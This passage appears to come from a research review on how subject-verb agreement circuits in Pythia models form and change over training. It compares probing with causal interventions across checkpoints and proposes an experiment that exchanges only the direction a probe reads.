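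Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the final checkpoint. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. They then measured each stage's contribution at the checkpoints after the circuit had formed. The contributions were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, and did not shift dramatically when individual heads dropped out.

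They tested the stability of an algorithm only on this task. For subject-verb agreement, they report the models' performance, the size of the circuits, and how much the circuits' components overlap over time. Larger models need larger circuits for agreement (a correlation of 0.72 between circuit size and model size), and their circuits tend to fluctuate less.

The two studies are compatible because they describe the models at different levels of detail. In Pythia-1B, agreement always works by sending the subject's number to the last word through a late attention head, which is a stable algorithm in the sense of Tigges and colleagues. Tigges and colleagues also treat each layer's whole block of neurons as one component of a circuit. A block would stay in the circuit whether agreement depended on 500 of its neurons or on five, so their circuits would not show the shrinkage that Yao and colleagues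 found. The extra path through the preposition could count as a new algorithm or a variation on the old one, depending on how finely one describes an algorithm.

### What a flat probe curve would have hidden

Yao and colleagues do not plot a probe curve, but its shape can be roughly inferred. A probe for the subject's number, applied to the subject, would probably be near its ceiling by step 2,000, since the noun's form shows its number. Its accuracy would then stay flat while the number of neurons that matter fell from hundreds to a few dozen and control of the verb moved to another head. These changes would also have been hard to detect from the accuracy of the verb choices, which fell only slightly.

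Such a flat line would mislead anyone studying how the model works at an intermediate step. The layer 13 head is the most important one in the finished Pythia-1B, but at step 2,000 it scores below 3.5%. A researcher who disabled it at that step would see almost no change in agreement and might wrongly conclude that the model did not yet use grammatical number.

Separate probes for each layer, applied to the last word instead of the subject, could have caught part of the change. Most of the number information reaches the last word in layer 15 at step 2,000 and in layer 13 by the end of training, so these probes should show number becoming readable in earlier layers as training proceeds. A probe on a weighted mix of all layers, like the one that Liu and colleagues fitted to RoBERTa, would blur this shift. Even the separate probes could only suggest that the route had changed, because the model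 may not use information that a probe can read.

### How far the agreement results reach

The interventions on checkpoints cover only agreement in one English construction, and agreement is among the easiest parts of grammar for models to learn. A circuit for island effects or for relations between clauses, which probes pick up late, might emerge more slowly or never become as compact. The test nouns are 16 words for people, such as "guard" and "doctor", each a single token. Extending the work to other languages would require tracing agreement that depends on more than singular and plural.

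The neuron counts are based on a threshold of 50%. With thresholds of 30% or 70%, the counts still fall over training in most runs, but at 70% the count for Pythia-1B rises again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues attribute this rise to the final circuit's heavier dependence on neurons near the verb, which the count leaves out. They also estimated each count by interpolating between powers of two, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

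Yao and colleagues selected the 18-neuron circuit partly by hand. They combined highly ranked neurons with a few found by another method, which gave 21 candidates, and then dropped the three whose removal mattered least. They do not claim that the circuit is complete or the smallest possible. They left out first-layer neurons because disabling them damaged the model's predictions in general, and they suspect that this layer creates the number information that the circuit only transports. The circuit therefore shows how the fully trained model moves number information, but not how it determines that a noun is plural.

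They hypothesise, but do not test, that the shrinkage occurs because an early, diffuse circuit forms from whatever features happen to be useful and then helps a more specialised one develop.

### Probes and interventions on the same checkpoints

Estimates of when agreement develops in Pythia currently come from separate studies. Wang and colleagues' number probe improved fastest at about step 300 in Pythia-410M, though it may have relied mostly on the last word before the verb until about step 1,000. At step 1,000, the two layer 15 heads of Pythia-1B already score 48% and 43%, so the model is using number. Between steps 512 and 2,000, the 410M models go from getting almost no sentence pairs right to getting almost all of them right. Pythia's public checkpoints are too sparse over this period to establish the order of these three changes.

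Wang and colleagues compared probes with the gradient of the loss at the same checkpoints, but computing a gradient is not an intervention. Bayazit and colleagues came closest, comparing how strongly a checkpoint encodes a feature with the effect of ablating that feature at the same checkpoint. Because their features came from a learned dictionary, the comparison does not show when a labelled property such as grammatical number emerges during pretraining.

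A direct test could use the ten Pythia-410M runs and the sentences of Yao and colleagues. Someone would have to retrain the models to about step 5,000, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. At each checkpoint, the researcher would train a linear probe in every layer to predict the subject's number from the representation of the last word before the verb, then test it on unseen nouns. Half the sentences should have an intervening noun of the opposite number, so the probe cannot succeed by using the number of the nearest noun.

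The researcher would then exchange only what the probe reads. If $u$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the representations in the two sentences of a pair, the altered representation is

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

This intervention replaces the coordinate of $h_b$ along the probe's direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Exchanging the entire vector gives a ceiling for the effect, and exchanging the coordinate along a random direction gives a floor. Comparing the curves at a given layer and training step would separate cases that a probe alone cannot distinguish.

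| Probe accuracy | Effect of exchanging the probe's direction | Effect of exchanging the whole vector | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | Large | The model uses what the probe reads |
| High | None | Large | The model uses number, but from other directions |
| High | None | None | Number is readable at this point, but the model does not use it from here |
| At chance | None | Large | The model uses number in a form that the probe misses |

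Sufficiency would be a poor scale for the first few hundred steps. Its denominator is the difference between two agreement gaps that are both close to zero, so noise could produce scores of any size, which is why Yao and colleagues omitted their earliest checkpoints from the ranking of heads. Plotting the change in the gap itself avoids the division, and would also show the stage at which grammatical number has begun to shift the odds of "are" while the model still answers "is" every time.
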